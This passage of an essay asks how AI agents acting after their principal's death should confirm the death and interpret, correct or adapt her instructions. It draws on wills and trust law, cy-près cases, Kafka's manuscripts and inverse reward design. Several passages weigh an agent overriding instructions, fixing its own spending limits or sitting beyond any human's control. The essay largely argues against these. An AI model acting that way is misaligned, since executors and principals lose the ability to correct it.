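An AI agent can defeat this kind of timer by accident. Google counts reading or sending an email as use of the account, and for the two-year rule it also treats an account with a current Google subscription as active. If the photographer's agent signs in as her to answer licensing requests, Google may never detect that she has gone, and the people she chose will receive nothing. Only a command from Earth resets Voyager's timer, so the spacecraft's own activity can't keep it from running out. An AI agent's timer should likewise reset only when the principal does something that the agent can't do for her. A call-home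 clause, which instead makes the agent check in with an outside body, would at least let someone else notice her absence.

Apple and Facebook wait for someone to report the death. At Apple, a legacy contact whom the owner named in advance must supply an access key and, in most countries, a death certificate. Apple also emails the account, which gives a living owner some chance to object. After Apple approves the request, the contact has three years to retrieve the data before Apple deletes it.

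Facebook lets a legacy contact write a notice for the top of the dead person's page, change the profile picture and answer friend requests, but not log in as the dead person or read private messages, according to its *Adding a Legacy Contact* (2015). The page becomes a memorial unless the owner asked for deletion, according to the Digital Death Directory.

Facebook has memorialised the accounts of living people after false reports of their deaths. The Next Web's *If someone falsely reports you as being deceased to Facebook* (2012) describes a user who tried to log in and found that the account was now a memorial. The writer Taslima Nasreen, who has received death threats from Islamist groups, complained that Facebook had memorialised her account three times because of reports by people who wanted her dead (Global Voices, 2022). She could get the account back each time because Facebook's default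 is reversible. If the default had been deletion, one successful false report would have erased her account permanently.

*WAKE* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents, combines a timer with human confirmation. If the owner is silent for long enough, the agent tries to reach them directly, then through other channels and emergency contacts. Someone the owner has named must then confirm the death. After that, the agent pauses discretionary work, keeps critical tasks running, sends the owner's final messages and gives people access to what the owner left them. This is a sensible order for gathering evidence, but the pause comes too late. Pausing is most useful while the agent is still unsure whether the owner is dead. Once the agent has sent the final messages, nobody can undo the harm done by a mistaken confirmation.

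An executor currently has to notify each company of a death separately. The OpenID Foundation's *Why digital estates need standards, and why we need them now* calls for common rules that would treat death and incapacity as standard events in the life of an account. A shared, verifiable notice of death would help AI agents too, but it would make a forged notice more damaging.

### The Afterlife Delegation Protocol

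Hu and Long published the Afterlife Delegation Protocol in August 2026. It is speculative design, a way of studying a possible future by building a convincing piece of it and seeing how people respond. Visitors to the project's working website can write instructions for an agent that would act for them after death, but these are only simulations, and nobody's agent has taken over after a real death.

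An AI system first interviews each participant at length. It asks what the agent may say and to whom, whether the agent may speak as the dead person or only about them, what it may spend, what it must never do and what should make it stop. The interviewer returns to contradictions, such as when someone forbids the agent to have money but gives it duties that cost money. Participants can revise their answers weeks later.

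Participants can also test their own agent in a sandbox, a closed simulation with no outside effects, by talking to it as if they had already died. They watch it deal with a grieving relative, an impostor and a request they hadn't foreseen, then rewrite any instructions that failed. This seems to be the most useful part of the design for ordinary agents. If the photographer had tested her agent with a request from a funeral insurer, she might have explained what she meant by "respect".

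Hu and Long report four early observations from an ongoing collection. These are anecdotes, and say nothing about how common such wishes are:

- One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos for ever and retouch the bad ones: "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive."
- A participant from a Chinese background of ancestor veneration wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren at the Qingming festival each year. The grandchildren could send it cryptocurrency as an offering, which it would spend on its own computing.
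- Some Buddhist participants wanted an agent that would go on giving to others through all of their future lives, although their tradition teaches people to let go.
- Christian participants tended to allow the agent to speak about them but never as them. One asked whether it could keep making amends for a wrong they had done.

The protocol would run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single party controls. Software there can't observe a death, so it has to rely on testimony. Anyone who puts down a deposit may claim that the principal has died. The principal chooses in advance which kinds of evidence strengthen such a claim, such as official registries, a group of human witnesses or the principal's own silence, which counts for more the longer it lasts. The claim is then open to challenge for a period that is shorter when the evidence is stronger. Any authenticated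 sign of life from the principal defeats the claim, however strong the evidence, and the claimant loses the deposit. Guardians can suspend the process if the principal is incapacitated but alive.

The principal also decides what counts as death. It could mean that the heart has stopped, that the brain has stopped, that a court has declared the person dead, or even that the cryptographic key that proves their identity has been lost.

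In line with the reasoning above, this procedure accepts delay to avoid a false declaration. But the veto is only as reliable as the authentication. A kidnapped principal may be unable to send a sign of life, and after she dies, a thief with her key could send one, as could her own AI agent if she had let it use the key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes scenarios in which criminals forge proofs of death and suppress genuine ones. Hu and Long acknowledge that money payable on death creates a motive for murder, that the protocol can't prevent someone from forcing a principal to check in, and that it will eventually declare some missing people dead who are still alive.

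Once the protocol accepts the death, the principal's instructions become permanent and the money passes to the agent. The agent then repeatedly reads the instructions, observes the world, plans, acts and records what it did. It can move to newer AI models, but the original instructions still bind it. It spends only the investment income from its funds and cuts back its activities in stages if that income falls. When it can no longer afford to run, it goes dormant, and anyone can revive it with a donation.

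In Hu and Long's design, no relative, court or platform can override the agent. The only way to end it is a mechanism that the principal agreed to in advance, such as a joint decision by descendants, a court's attestation or a community vote. Hu and Long recognize that this is dangerous. Such an agent would have obeyed Franz Kafka's request to burn his manuscripts, including *The Trial*, which survives because his friend Max Brod refused.

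The design is cautious about accepting a death but offers almost no remedy if it accepts one by mistake. Suppose the photographer came back after five years in a foreign prison. A sign of life from her would have defeated a pending claim, but Hu and Long describe no procedure for returning the money or reopening her instructions once the agent has taken over. She could only try the termination mechanism she had once chosen, which might no longer work. A simpler scheme for bequeathing digital tokens, published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, lets any executor cancel a declaration of death while a court settles the dispute, after which the process can start again. Hu and Long's agent could provide some of the same protection by only preserving what she left for the first few years.

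## How should instructions be read when their author cannot explain them?

An agent that knows its principal is dead still has to work out what her instructions mean. Courts face this problem with every will, because a will takes effect only when the person who made it, the testator, can no longer explain it. A judge may defeat what the testator wanted by reading the words too strictly, or substitute someone else's wishes by reading them too freely.

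### The words and the armchair

Under the plain-meaning rule, a court gives the words of a will their ordinary meaning. If that meaning is clear, the court refuses to hear other evidence of what the testator wanted. The Supreme Court of California's *Estate of Duke* (2015) recounts a harsh example from 1965, *Estate of Barnes*. A woman left everything to her husband, or to her nephew if she and her husband died within two weeks of each other. Her husband died first, and she lived for several more years without changing the will. The nephew's mother testified that he often visited the woman, who introduced him as her own son, and that the other relatives stayed away. But the will didn't cover what had happened, and the judges thought choosing the nephew would be "forbidden conjecture". The property went to her legal heirs, who did not include the nephew.

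The rule is sensible because the text is the only thing the testator certainly approved, and witnesses who come forward after a death often stand to gain from their testimony.

English judges soften the rule by reading the words in light of the testator's circumstances. In 1880 Lord Justice James suggested that a court should place itself in the testator's armchair. This approach also helped in a Californian case, where a woman had left her property to the "Broude Trust Fund". The court learned that she used to call her brothers and sisters the "Broude Trust", and they inherited.

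In *Marley v Rawlings & Anor* (2014), the UK Supreme Court set out the modern English approach to interpreting wills, which is the same as for commercial contracts. Judges consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the purpose of the document, its other provisions, the facts its author knew when signing it, and common sense. They normally ignore direct evidence of intention, such as what a testator told her lawyer, but a 1982 statute lets them use it if part of the will is meaningless or ambiguous.

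The photographer's word "respect" is vague enough to allow almost anything. To read it from her position at the time, the agent would look at the licences she had granted and refused before she wrote the instruction. If she had turned down two funeral companies, that would be almost enough reason to refuse the insurer. An email she sent a year after the instruction is harder to use, because it could show either what she had always meant or that she had changed her mind.

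New Jersey's courts go further and look for a testator's "probable intent", what she would probably have wanted if she had foreseen the situation. In *Engle v. Siegel* (1977), a couple had died with their children in a hotel fire. Their wills left the property equally to his mother and hers, but his mother was already dead. Under the usual rules, the wife's mother would have taken everything. The court gave half to the husband's side because the evidence suggested the couple wanted to divide their property between the two families. The result was humane, but the judges also relied on what they called "common human impulses", and that test would work badly for a testator whose impulses were unusual.

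### Correcting a mistake

Sometimes the words are clear but don't express what their author meant. Irving Duke, a Californian, wrote his own will in 1984, leaving everything to his wife, or to two charities if he and his wife died "at the same moment". She died in 2002 and he died in 2007. Two nephews claimed the estate because the will didn't cover this case. The lower courts followed *Barnes* and agreed, even though the appeal judges doubted that Duke would have wanted the nephews to win.

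The Supreme Court of California abandoned the old rule. It held that a court may correct even an unambiguous will if clear and convincing evidence shows that the testator made a mistake in expressing what he wanted, and also shows what he specifically wanted when he wrote the will. That standard of proof is stricter than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases. The judges sent Duke's case back to the probate court to weigh the evidence.

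The nephews objected that a dead man can't contradict invented evidence, and that anybody can claim to be the person he meant to benefit. The judges replied that courts already hear evidence of a dead person's intent when a will is ambiguous or a trust needs correcting, and that the strict standard would filter out weak claims. Refusing every correction would also give property to people the testator never meant to benefit.

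Section 2-805 of the Uniform Probate Code is broader. The version in the Maine Legislature's *Reformation to correct mistakes* covers mistakes "of fact or law, whether in expression or inducement". A mistake in inducement is a false belief that led the testator to write what she did, as when a mother leaves nothing to a son she wrongly believes is dead.

The Californian judges gave no opinion on whether a court could change a will that contains the gift its author intended but doesn't achieve his purpose. For example, a man might leave a relative a fixed sum, meaning to support her for life, and the sum might prove too small. To improve on the gift, a court would have to guess what he would have written had he known. A court also could not correct Duke's will if he had simply failed to update it after his wife died. The fisherman's portrait raises the same difficulty, because the photographer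 made no mistake in her instructions and only lost the chance to revise them.

In *Marley v Rawlings*, nobody doubted what the testator wanted. Alfred and Maureen Rawlings had matching wills drawn up, each leaving everything to the other and then to Terry Marley, whom they treated as a son. In 1999 their solicitor gave each of them the other's will by mistake, and they signed. Nobody noticed, even when Maureen died in 2003. Alfred died in 2006, leaving about £70,000 and a will written for his wife. If that will was invalid, the couple's two sons would inherit, and both lower courts ruled for them.

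Marley's lawyers argued that anyone who read the two wills together could see what Alfred's meant. Lord Neuberger, who wrote the main judgment, declined to decide whether interpretation could go that far. The lawyers also proposed deleting phrases so that the remaining text gave everything to Marley. Lord Neuberger rejected this as close to a word game that worked only because Maureen had died first. But the 1982 statute allows a court to correct a "clerical error" in a will, and he held that this includes any slip in routine office work, such as putting the wrong document in an envelope. The court replaced the text of Alfred's will with the text of Maureen's.

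When a court interprets a will, it decides what the will has always meant, but when asked to correct one, it can refuse or attach conditions, for instance because other people have relied on the uncorrected version. Applicants normally have six months from the grant of probate to request a correction. Executors who have already paid out under the original wording after that time are protected.

An AI agent should also distinguish between interpreting its instructions and correcting them. It has to interpret them to do anything at all, but correcting them is riskier because some exist to restrain the agent. Suppose the photographer limited spending on storage to $100 a month and the bill is $1,000. The agent might be right that she left out a zero, but a limit does little to restrain an agent that can fix apparent typing errors in it. The agent should take the evidence to the executor.

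### Defaults and unstated limits

For some common gaps in wills, the law has default rules that apply unless the testator chose something else. Suppose the photographer leaves her old Leica to her assistant and then sells it. The assistant gets nothing under the traditional rule, but if she bought another camera to replace the Leica, the Uniform Probate Code gives him that one.

If a beneficiary dies before the person who made the will, the gift normally lapses and joins the rest of the estate. Most American states make an exception for close relatives. If the photographer leaves $10,000 to her brother and he dies first, his children receive it, but the same gift to a friend would lapse.

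These rules are guesses about what most people want. They are cheap to apply, and anyone who dislikes one can write something different. Companies that run AI agents could publish defaults of this kind, such as holding a payment when the recipient no longer exists, and show them to users who are still alive to object. (Purposes that have failed altogether need a separate doctrine.)

A court may also impose a limit that conflicts with the text. In 1882 Elmer Palmer, aged 16, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property and was thinking of changing the will. The will was valid, and New York's statutes had no exception for murderers. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the state's highest court still refused to let him inherit. In the opinion, published by the New York Courts, Judge Robert Earl found it "inconceivable" that legislators had meant to reward a murderer. He held that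 all laws and contracts are subject to basic common-law maxims, including that nobody may profit from their own wrong. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, Earl drew on a recent decision against a man who had insured someone's life and then murdered him.

Judge John Clinton Gray dissented. The legislature had specified the ways a will could be revoked, and none of them had occurred. Palmer had also been convicted and sentenced, and Gray thought the court had no right to add to his punishment.

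An agent that pays out money on a death needs a limit like Earl's. But an agent with a general power to find unstated limits could override any instruction it disapproved of. *Riggs* is easy to defend because almost everyone, including the grandfather, would have accepted the exception if someone had raised it. An AI agent could reasonably make only exceptions as obvious as this one. Even then, it should only suspend the payment, since it is in no position to decide who is guilty of murder.

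### What executors and trustees may decide

Principals also leave some decisions open on purpose. An executor usually chooses when to sell a house or whether to dispute a debt, but can't change who inherits. The trustee of a discretionary trust has more freedom and may decide which beneficiaries receive money, how much and when.

Even a trustee with "absolute" discretion must act in good faith and respect the purposes of the trust and the interests of its beneficiaries, under Kansas's version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute (Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, *Discretionary powers*). Under Colorado's version, a trustee who meets these duties honestly and with a proper motive has not abused the discretion (Public.Law, *Discretionary powers*). In a 1918 English case, a trustee refused to release money to her daughter because she disapproved of her daughter's husband. The court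 overrode her because she had never considered whether the money would be good for her daughter.

Settlors often guide trustees with a letter of wishes. In *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (High Court of Justice, 2008), Mr Justice Briggs described such letters as non-binding requests for trustees to take certain matters into account. The letters let trustees respond to events the settlor didn't foresee. They are also usually private, so a settlor can mention a son's gambling without putting it in a document the son has a right to read.

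English trustees generally don't have to give beneficiaries their reasons either. Judges have defended this since 1851, partly because disclosing reasons can embitter a family. Briggs acknowledged that a beneficiary may need the letter to tell whether the trustees are doing their job. The photographer's agent might also need to keep her comments about her relatives from those relatives, but it has no similar grounds for keeping its own reasons from whoever supervises it.

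Trustees can also follow a settlor's wishes too closely. In the UK Supreme Court case *Pitt v Holt* (2013), Lord Walker wrote that the settlor's wishes are always relevant but must not displace the trustees' own judgement. He cited a case in which a farmer appointed friends as trustees, and they signed whatever he gave them because they thought it would be intrusive to read it. In another case, a settlor named Barr wanted 40 per cent of a fund to go into trusts for his sons and their families. His adviser told the trustee 60 per cent, and the trustee acted on it. The judge found that the trustee had failed in its duty to learn Barr's true wishes, because it had neither asked for them in writing nor shown him the draft. Barr was alive when the error came to light. An AI agent's principal may not be, so the agent should check its understanding of an instruction with her while she can still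 correct it.

*Pitt v Holt* concerned decisions that trustees and others had made with poor information. After Derek Pitt suffered severe head injuries in a road accident, a court appointed his wife to manage his affairs, and she put his £1.2 million settlement into a trust. Her financial advisers hadn't mentioned inheritance tax. By 2010 the potential bill, with interest and penalties, was between £200,000 and £300,000.

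The court distinguished two kinds of error. If trustees do something they have no power to do, it is void. If they act within their powers but overlook something relevant, the decision stands unless a court sets it aside, and a court can do that only if the oversight was serious enough to breach their duty. Mrs Pitt had relied on apparently competent advice, so she had breached no duty. Trustees don't have to be right every time. (She won anyway, on the separate ground that she had made a serious mistake.)

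This also seems a fair way to judge an AI agent's decisions. Hindsight would make almost any agent look careless, and an agent that expected punishment for every bad result would refuse to decide anything. But a reviewer has to know what the agent considered, so the test depends on an honest record made at the time.

### Kafka's manuscripts

Max Brod's refusal to burn Franz Kafka's papers is a difficult case under all these rules. Kafka died in 1924 and left two notes asking Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, diaries and letters. In one he spared a few published works, though he didn't want anyone to reprint them. Brod published *The Trial* in 1925 and *The Castle* in 1926.

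Brod defended himself mainly by pointing to Kafka's choice of agent. Brod said he had told Kafka several years earlier that he would refuse any such request, so Kafka could have asked someone else if he had been serious. Kafka had also gone on publishing, and was correcting the proofs of a book of stories in his last weeks, which would be odd if he wanted his writing to disappear. On this view, the notes recorded a mood, and Brod knew Kafka well enough to recognise it as one. Burning the papers would also have been irreversible, whereas if Brod was wrong to keep them, someone could still burn them later.

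The case against Brod starts with Kafka's instructions, which were clear and written twice. Only Brod reported the conversation, and he had an obvious interest in justifying what he did. Kafka may have asked Brod because he was his closest friend, or because he found it hard to destroy the papers himself. A writer can also be happy to publish his finished stories while wanting nobody to see his unfinished novels. The fact that millions of readers have enjoyed *The Trial* has no bearing on what Kafka wanted.

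Brod would probably lose under the rules for wills, because Kafka's notes contain no ambiguity or clerical error. At most, Brod could argue that Kafka might have changed his mind, but the judges in *Duke* declined to endorse that kind of guess. Brod has a better case if the notes are like a letter of wishes, since he could then give them weight and still decide for himself. But his arguments are much stronger for keeping the papers than for publishing them. He could have locked them away for fifty years, which would have protected Kafka's privacy while most of the people he wrote about were alive and left the final decision to someone with less to gain.

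An AI agent would have a weaker case than Brod for refusing. It is unlikely to have been its principal's friend for twenty years, or to have told her in advance that it would disobey. Many people may also use the same model, and if it became known for saving manuscripts it was told to destroy, all of them would have reason to stop trusting it with private papers.

If the photographer had told her agent to delete her diaries after her death, the agent should keep them encrypted and unread and pass her instruction to the executor, who has the legal authority to destroy them. The executor could still ignore the instruction, as Max Brod did when he published the papers Kafka had asked him to burn. If she wants to be sure the diaries are destroyed, she should have them deleted while she is alive.

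### Inverse reward design

The computer science paper *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical version of the armchair rule. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot, Rob, to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that took its reward function literally might drive straight into it.

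Their solution is for Rob to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the situations she had in mind. They assume that Alice is more likely to write a given reward function if it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true value of what a robot would do in training if it followed the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Rob uses Bayes' rule to infer what she may have wanted from what she wrote. Her written reward is strong evidence that she dislikes grass, because there was grass in training and a robot that avoided it would have displeased her if she liked it. The reward provides no evidence about lava, which was absent from training, because she would have written the same thing whether she hated lava or loved it.

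An invented example shows how this affects Rob's behaviour. Rob earns 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes four steps, one of them across lava, and the long route takes seven steps on dirt. Suppose crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 to Alice.

| Route | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
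|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Long, on dirt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that takes its instructions literally counts lava as 0 and takes the short route. A robot that is uncertain about lava but acts on the average of the possibilities also takes the short route. Only a robot that compares the worst cases takes the long way round. Rob is therefore cautious only if he is uncertain about what Alice left out and also chooses to guard against the worst possibility.

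The same reasoning applies to the photographer's licensing rule. Suppose that, before reading it, the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she would object to any particular use of her pictures. If she disliked magazines, there is perhaps a 5 per cent chance that she would still have written such a generous rule, since magazines asked her all the time. If she didn't mind them, she would certainly have written it. Reading the rule therefore cuts the chance that she objects to magazines from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. Now suppose a company asks to use the portraits to generate faces of people who don't exist. If she had never heard of this use, she would have written the same rule whether or not she would have objected to it, so the chance that she would object is still 50 per cent.

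Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Their robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that followed its instructions literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when software had first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robot sometimes headed for lava that the software had labelled as target. Hadfield-Menell's robot had more trouble working out what it was unsure about, because it had to reason from behaviour based on the software's labels instead of the raw measurements. An agent that puts every new request into an existing category, such as "commercial use", could similarly fail to notice that the request is new.

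A cautious robot also needs an outcome to treat as neutral. When the researchers used the robot's starting position, it tended to stay where it was if it was very unsure. They got better results with typical conditions from training, which made the robot look for something familiar to do. For the photographer's agent, the first choice would mean granting no licences, and the second would mean granting only the kinds she used to grant. The researchers suspect the second worked well because their test maps closely resembled the training map, so it may work less well for an agent acting decades after its principal's death.

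The method also makes Rob avoid good surprises. He would go round the strange new square even if it were a pot of gold. The researchers expected the main remedy to be asking the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea for a designer who knows the true reward implicitly and can reveal more of it by answering. An agent whose principal is dead can't ask her, so it will either miss opportunities or take risks she might have hated.

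Rob also has to know which situations Alice considered. Her training map is on file, but most people leave no record of what they had in mind when they wrote an instruction. The photographer could add a line such as "I was thinking of books, magazines and exhibitions". This would take her a few seconds, and the agent would then know which requests her rule was about.

### How language models read instructions

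A modern language model has far more information to draw on than Rob, because it was trained on a great deal of text about photographers, insurers and wills. It can often fill a gap as a sensible person would. Riedl and Desai argue that alignment training helps, because a model that follows instructions better is also better at inferring what the user left out. But they mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees. Although a shopper usually wants the best price, it isn't obvious whether an agent should pay more or buy none when a bird flu outbreak makes eggs scarce.

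An agent must also notice that an instruction has a gap. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents tasks with important details missing. The agents had trouble telling these tasks from fully specified ones. They did much better when they could get the details from a simulated user, but an agent whose principal is dead cannot ask that person for them.

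Their readings may also be unstable. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama and colleagues asked language models about the meaning of legal texts and varied the format of the questions. Some models reached very different conclusions about the same text, and their answers matched those of ordinary people only weakly or moderately. Models have improved a great deal since both studies, but the problem is worth testing for because a dead principal can't object when her agent's reading changes.

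The photographer's agent could test itself by giving its model the insurer's request in several wordings. If the answers differ, it should treat the instruction as ambiguous and leave the decision to the executor. It should repeat the test when its operator replaces the underlying model, and compare the new model's answers with decisions the photographer made herself. Otherwise a software update could change how the agent interprets "respect" years after her death.

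## What should happen when the instructions no longer fit the world?

An agent can understand an instruction perfectly and still be unable to follow it. Suppose the photographer's local library closes ten years after her death. Her agent knows which library she meant, but can no longer pay it. A legal doctrine called cy-près, from the Old French for "as near as possible", lets a court redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose, such as the library in the next town.

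The idea behind cy-près is much older than the name. *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine* (Ryan, 2023) recounts a Roman case in which a man left a city money for yearly games in his memory, but such games were illegal. The jurist Modestinus thought it unjust to give the money to the heirs. He advised them and the city's leading citizens to look for a lawful way to commemorate him.

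### Failure, wider intent and a new purpose

*Beyond Donor Intent* summarises the traditional American rules for cy-près. Anyone who asks a court to use it must prove that the gift's purpose is charitable, that the purpose has become impossible or impracticable, and that the donor had a general charitable intent, meaning that she would have preferred a revised gift to none. If the photographer cared only about that one library, the trust fails and the money goes back to her estate.

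A donor's general intent is hard to prove because most donors never consider what should happen if their original purpose fails. The relatives who would then get the money also have a reason to argue that the donor cared only about that purpose.

The Uniform Trust Code largely removes this obstacle by presuming a wider charitable aim. Section 413, which appears in the Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated 2023*, applies when a trust's purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The trust then survives, the heirs get nothing, and a court may apply the money "in a manner consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes". That wording gives a judge more freedom than "as near as possible". Settlors can still opt out by naming a relative to take the money if the purpose fails. Under the version in the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code*, the relative generally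 takes it, within certain time limits.

Section 412 of the code gives courts a separate power, which lawyers call deviation, to change administrative terms. These terms govern how a trustee pursues the trust's purpose. A court can change them if keeping them would be impracticable or wasteful or would impair the trust's administration. It should follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable, according to FindLaw's *Wyoming Statutes Title 4. Trusts § 4-10-413*, which reproduces Wyoming's version. If the photographer had told her trustee to pay the library by cheque and banks stopped accepting cheques, a court could allow another payment method without changing the purpose.

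### The English test

England has a longer list of grounds, in section 62 of the *Charities Act 2011*. A court can redirect a gift if, for example, the trustees have already achieved its purpose as far as possible, or if the purpose can use only part of the money. It can also redirect a gift whose purpose is no longer a "suitable and effective" way to use the property, given the spirit of the gift and present social and economic conditions. Section 67 (*Cy-près schemes*) lists three considerations for choosing a new purpose: the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to the original purpose, and the need for a purpose that is suitable and effective today.

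The Court of Appeal's decision in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General* (2023) shows how these considerations can conflict. In 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired banker, put £500,000 into a fund that was to grow until it could pay off the entire British national debt. Economists who gave evidence agreed that this was a reasonable hope at the time. By 2020 the fund held £512 million, or 0.026 per cent of a debt of about £2 trillion. A High Court judge found the chance of ever paying off the whole debt "vanishingly small" and ruled that cy-près applied.

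The Attorney General, who represents the public interest in charities, proposed using the money to pay down the debt immediately. The trustee, whose lawyer called this a futile gesture, wanted a new foundation that could support any charitable purpose in the United Kingdom. An economist calculated that the Attorney General's scheme would save the government £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to spend an extra £1.19 on each primary school pupil.

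The judge chose the Attorney General's scheme anyway, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. Lord Justice Lewison wrote that none of the three considerations automatically outranks the others, but that a court isn't free to choose whatever use of £600 million it thinks best. Farrer had wanted to benefit the nation by relieving it of debt. His deed even let the trustees pay off part of the debt in a national emergency, so the scheme gave priority to a use he had ranked second.

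English courts can therefore reopen a gift fairly easily, but they stay close to its original purpose when choosing a new one. How close depends on what they think the donor cared about. In 1643 Lady Campden left money to buy land that would bring in £10 a year, half for the poor of Kensington and half to apprentice poor boys. By 1881 the income was over £2,000 and Kensington had grown from a village into a wealthy suburb. The court let the charity pay for hospitals, schooling and evening classes. Lord Justice James, who had suggested the armchair test a year earlier, thought that insisting on apprenticeships would shut out most of the poor people Lady Campden had wanted to help. But in 1873 a judge refused to let a fund for freeing imprisoned debtors pay for a school for convicts' children, because he found no sign that its donors were interested in education.

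### An anti-slavery fund after abolition

The classic American case is *Jackson v. Phillips*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1867. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861. He left $10,000 to a board of trustees, including the campaigners William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, for books, newspapers, speeches and other means to "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left the board another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery while the judges were still considering whether the gifts were valid.

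Some of Jackson's heirs argued that his purpose was now complete. He had wanted to free the slaves, they said, and had left nothing to educate, feed or clothe them.

The judges disagreed. They held that if a charitable gift was valid when the donor died but later became impracticable or illegal, a court should apply it as near to his directions as possible, unless he had limited it to a particular institution or method. Jackson had hoped the board of his anti-slavery fund would become permanent. He set no end point for that fund, although he had also left money to campaign for women's rights under a board that was to last until women had equal rights. (The court struck down that gift because it did not regard changing the law as a charitable purpose.) The judges concluded that he had wanted to improve the condition of black Americans and that abolition had not finished this work. They treated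 his smaller gift, for fugitives, as further evidence of that wish.

This reasoning depends on how broadly a court describes the purpose. If Jackson's aim was to end slavery, it had been achieved, but if it was to improve black Americans' lives, much remained to be done. Nearly any purpose can survive if a judge describes it broadly enough, which is why the evidence from the rest of the will was so important.

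The court asked an official called a master to propose a new use for the money. Four of the seven acting trustees wanted to divide it between a charity running schools for freed slaves and the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper. The other three wanted the schools to get all of it. The newspaper was closer to the method Jackson had chosen, but the schools were closer to helping the people he had in mind. The master preferred the schools, reporting that the newspaper sold no more than 3,000 copies and would do little for freed people. The judges agreed. The remaining $1,049.90 of the fugitives' fund went to poor black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

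The judges relied partly on two English cases in which the donors' exact words had greatly affected how their money was spent. Lady Mico left £1,000 in 1670 to free poor slaves, without specifying where. After Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies, the English court spent her money on schools for the people it had freed. Thomas Betton left money in 1723 to free British slaves in Turkey or Barbary, on the North African coast. When hardly any British slaves were left there, the court refused to spend his money on the freed people in the colonies because he had named the places. It gave the money to charity schools in England and Wales, since he had also left money to charity schools in London.

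### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to help the county's needy and for other charitable purposes there. She put the San Francisco Foundation, which served five counties, in charge of the grants. The main asset was oil company stock, which the tax authorities valued at about $11.7 million and Shell bought in 1979 for over $253 million. By 1987 the trust was worth around $450 million, and Marin was the second-richest county in the United States. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes the case in detail.

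In 1984 the foundation asked a court for permission to spend part of the income in the other four counties. It argued that keeping so much money in a rich county was "impracticable" and "inefficient" when there was greater need nearby, though it didn't claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs. John Simon, a Yale law professor, called the rise in value a "posthumous surprise" and doubted that Buck would have kept the restriction if she had known about it. John Elliott Cook, her lawyer and next-door neighbour, was sure she would have kept it.

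Judge Homer Thompson refused to hear evidence comparing needs in Marin with those elsewhere. The foundation still had to show that its spending in Marin was inefficient, so its staff testified against grants they had praised, which infuriated the charities that had received them. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its request and resigned from the trust. Some groups from outside Marin continued the case, and in August 1986 Thompson ruled against them. He found that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin however much it was worth. The trust paid the lawyers' fees, which came to over $12 million.

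Nobody appealed, so the decision doesn't bind other courts. But it seems right on the facts, because the purpose was still possible and Marin had enough uses for the money. In January 1983 the foundation's own director had written that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the available income, and that he expected this to continue for at least five years.

Buck's wording also allowed some flexibility. Dale notes that Buck required the trust to spend its money in Marin but didn't require the benefits to stay there. The Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund* reports that the next year Thompson considered 21 proposals for major projects that would benefit "all humankind". An agent with an awkward restriction should look for this kind of flexibility before asking anyone to remove the restriction.

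### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes, a Philadelphia chemist who died in 1951, left a collection of paintings in a gallery in suburban Merion, under detailed restrictions. By 2002 his foundation was short of money, and it asked the county court to let it enlarge its board from five members to 15 and move the collection to central Philadelphia. Three other foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the collection moved.

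Judge Stanley Ott treated both requests as questions of deviation. According to Quimbee's *The Barnes Foundation, a Corporation*, the foundation argued that it couldn't survive financially without the three donors' help, which depended on the move. Early in 2004, Ott asked for evidence of how much money the foundation could raise by selling undisplayed art and a property called Ker-Feal, and for a study of whether the move made financial sense. Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* reports that he would allow the move only if it were the least drastic departure from Barnes's wishes. In December he decided that the foundation needed to move to avoid going broke, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported. The new building had to reproduce Barnes's arrangement of the paintings, according to GlobeSt's *Barnes Collection to Join Philly's Museum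 Mile* (2004).

Looking for the least drastic change is a good rule, and an AI agent could follow it by ranking its options by how much of the original instructions each one keeps. But the rule can fail if the judge never hears the less drastic options. A writer in the Broad Street Review complained that Ott later refused to hear proposals from the county that would have kept the foundation solvent in Merion. The emergency also depended partly on the terms of the $150 million offer, and few restrictions are safe if outsiders can make them impracticable by offering money to those who drop them.

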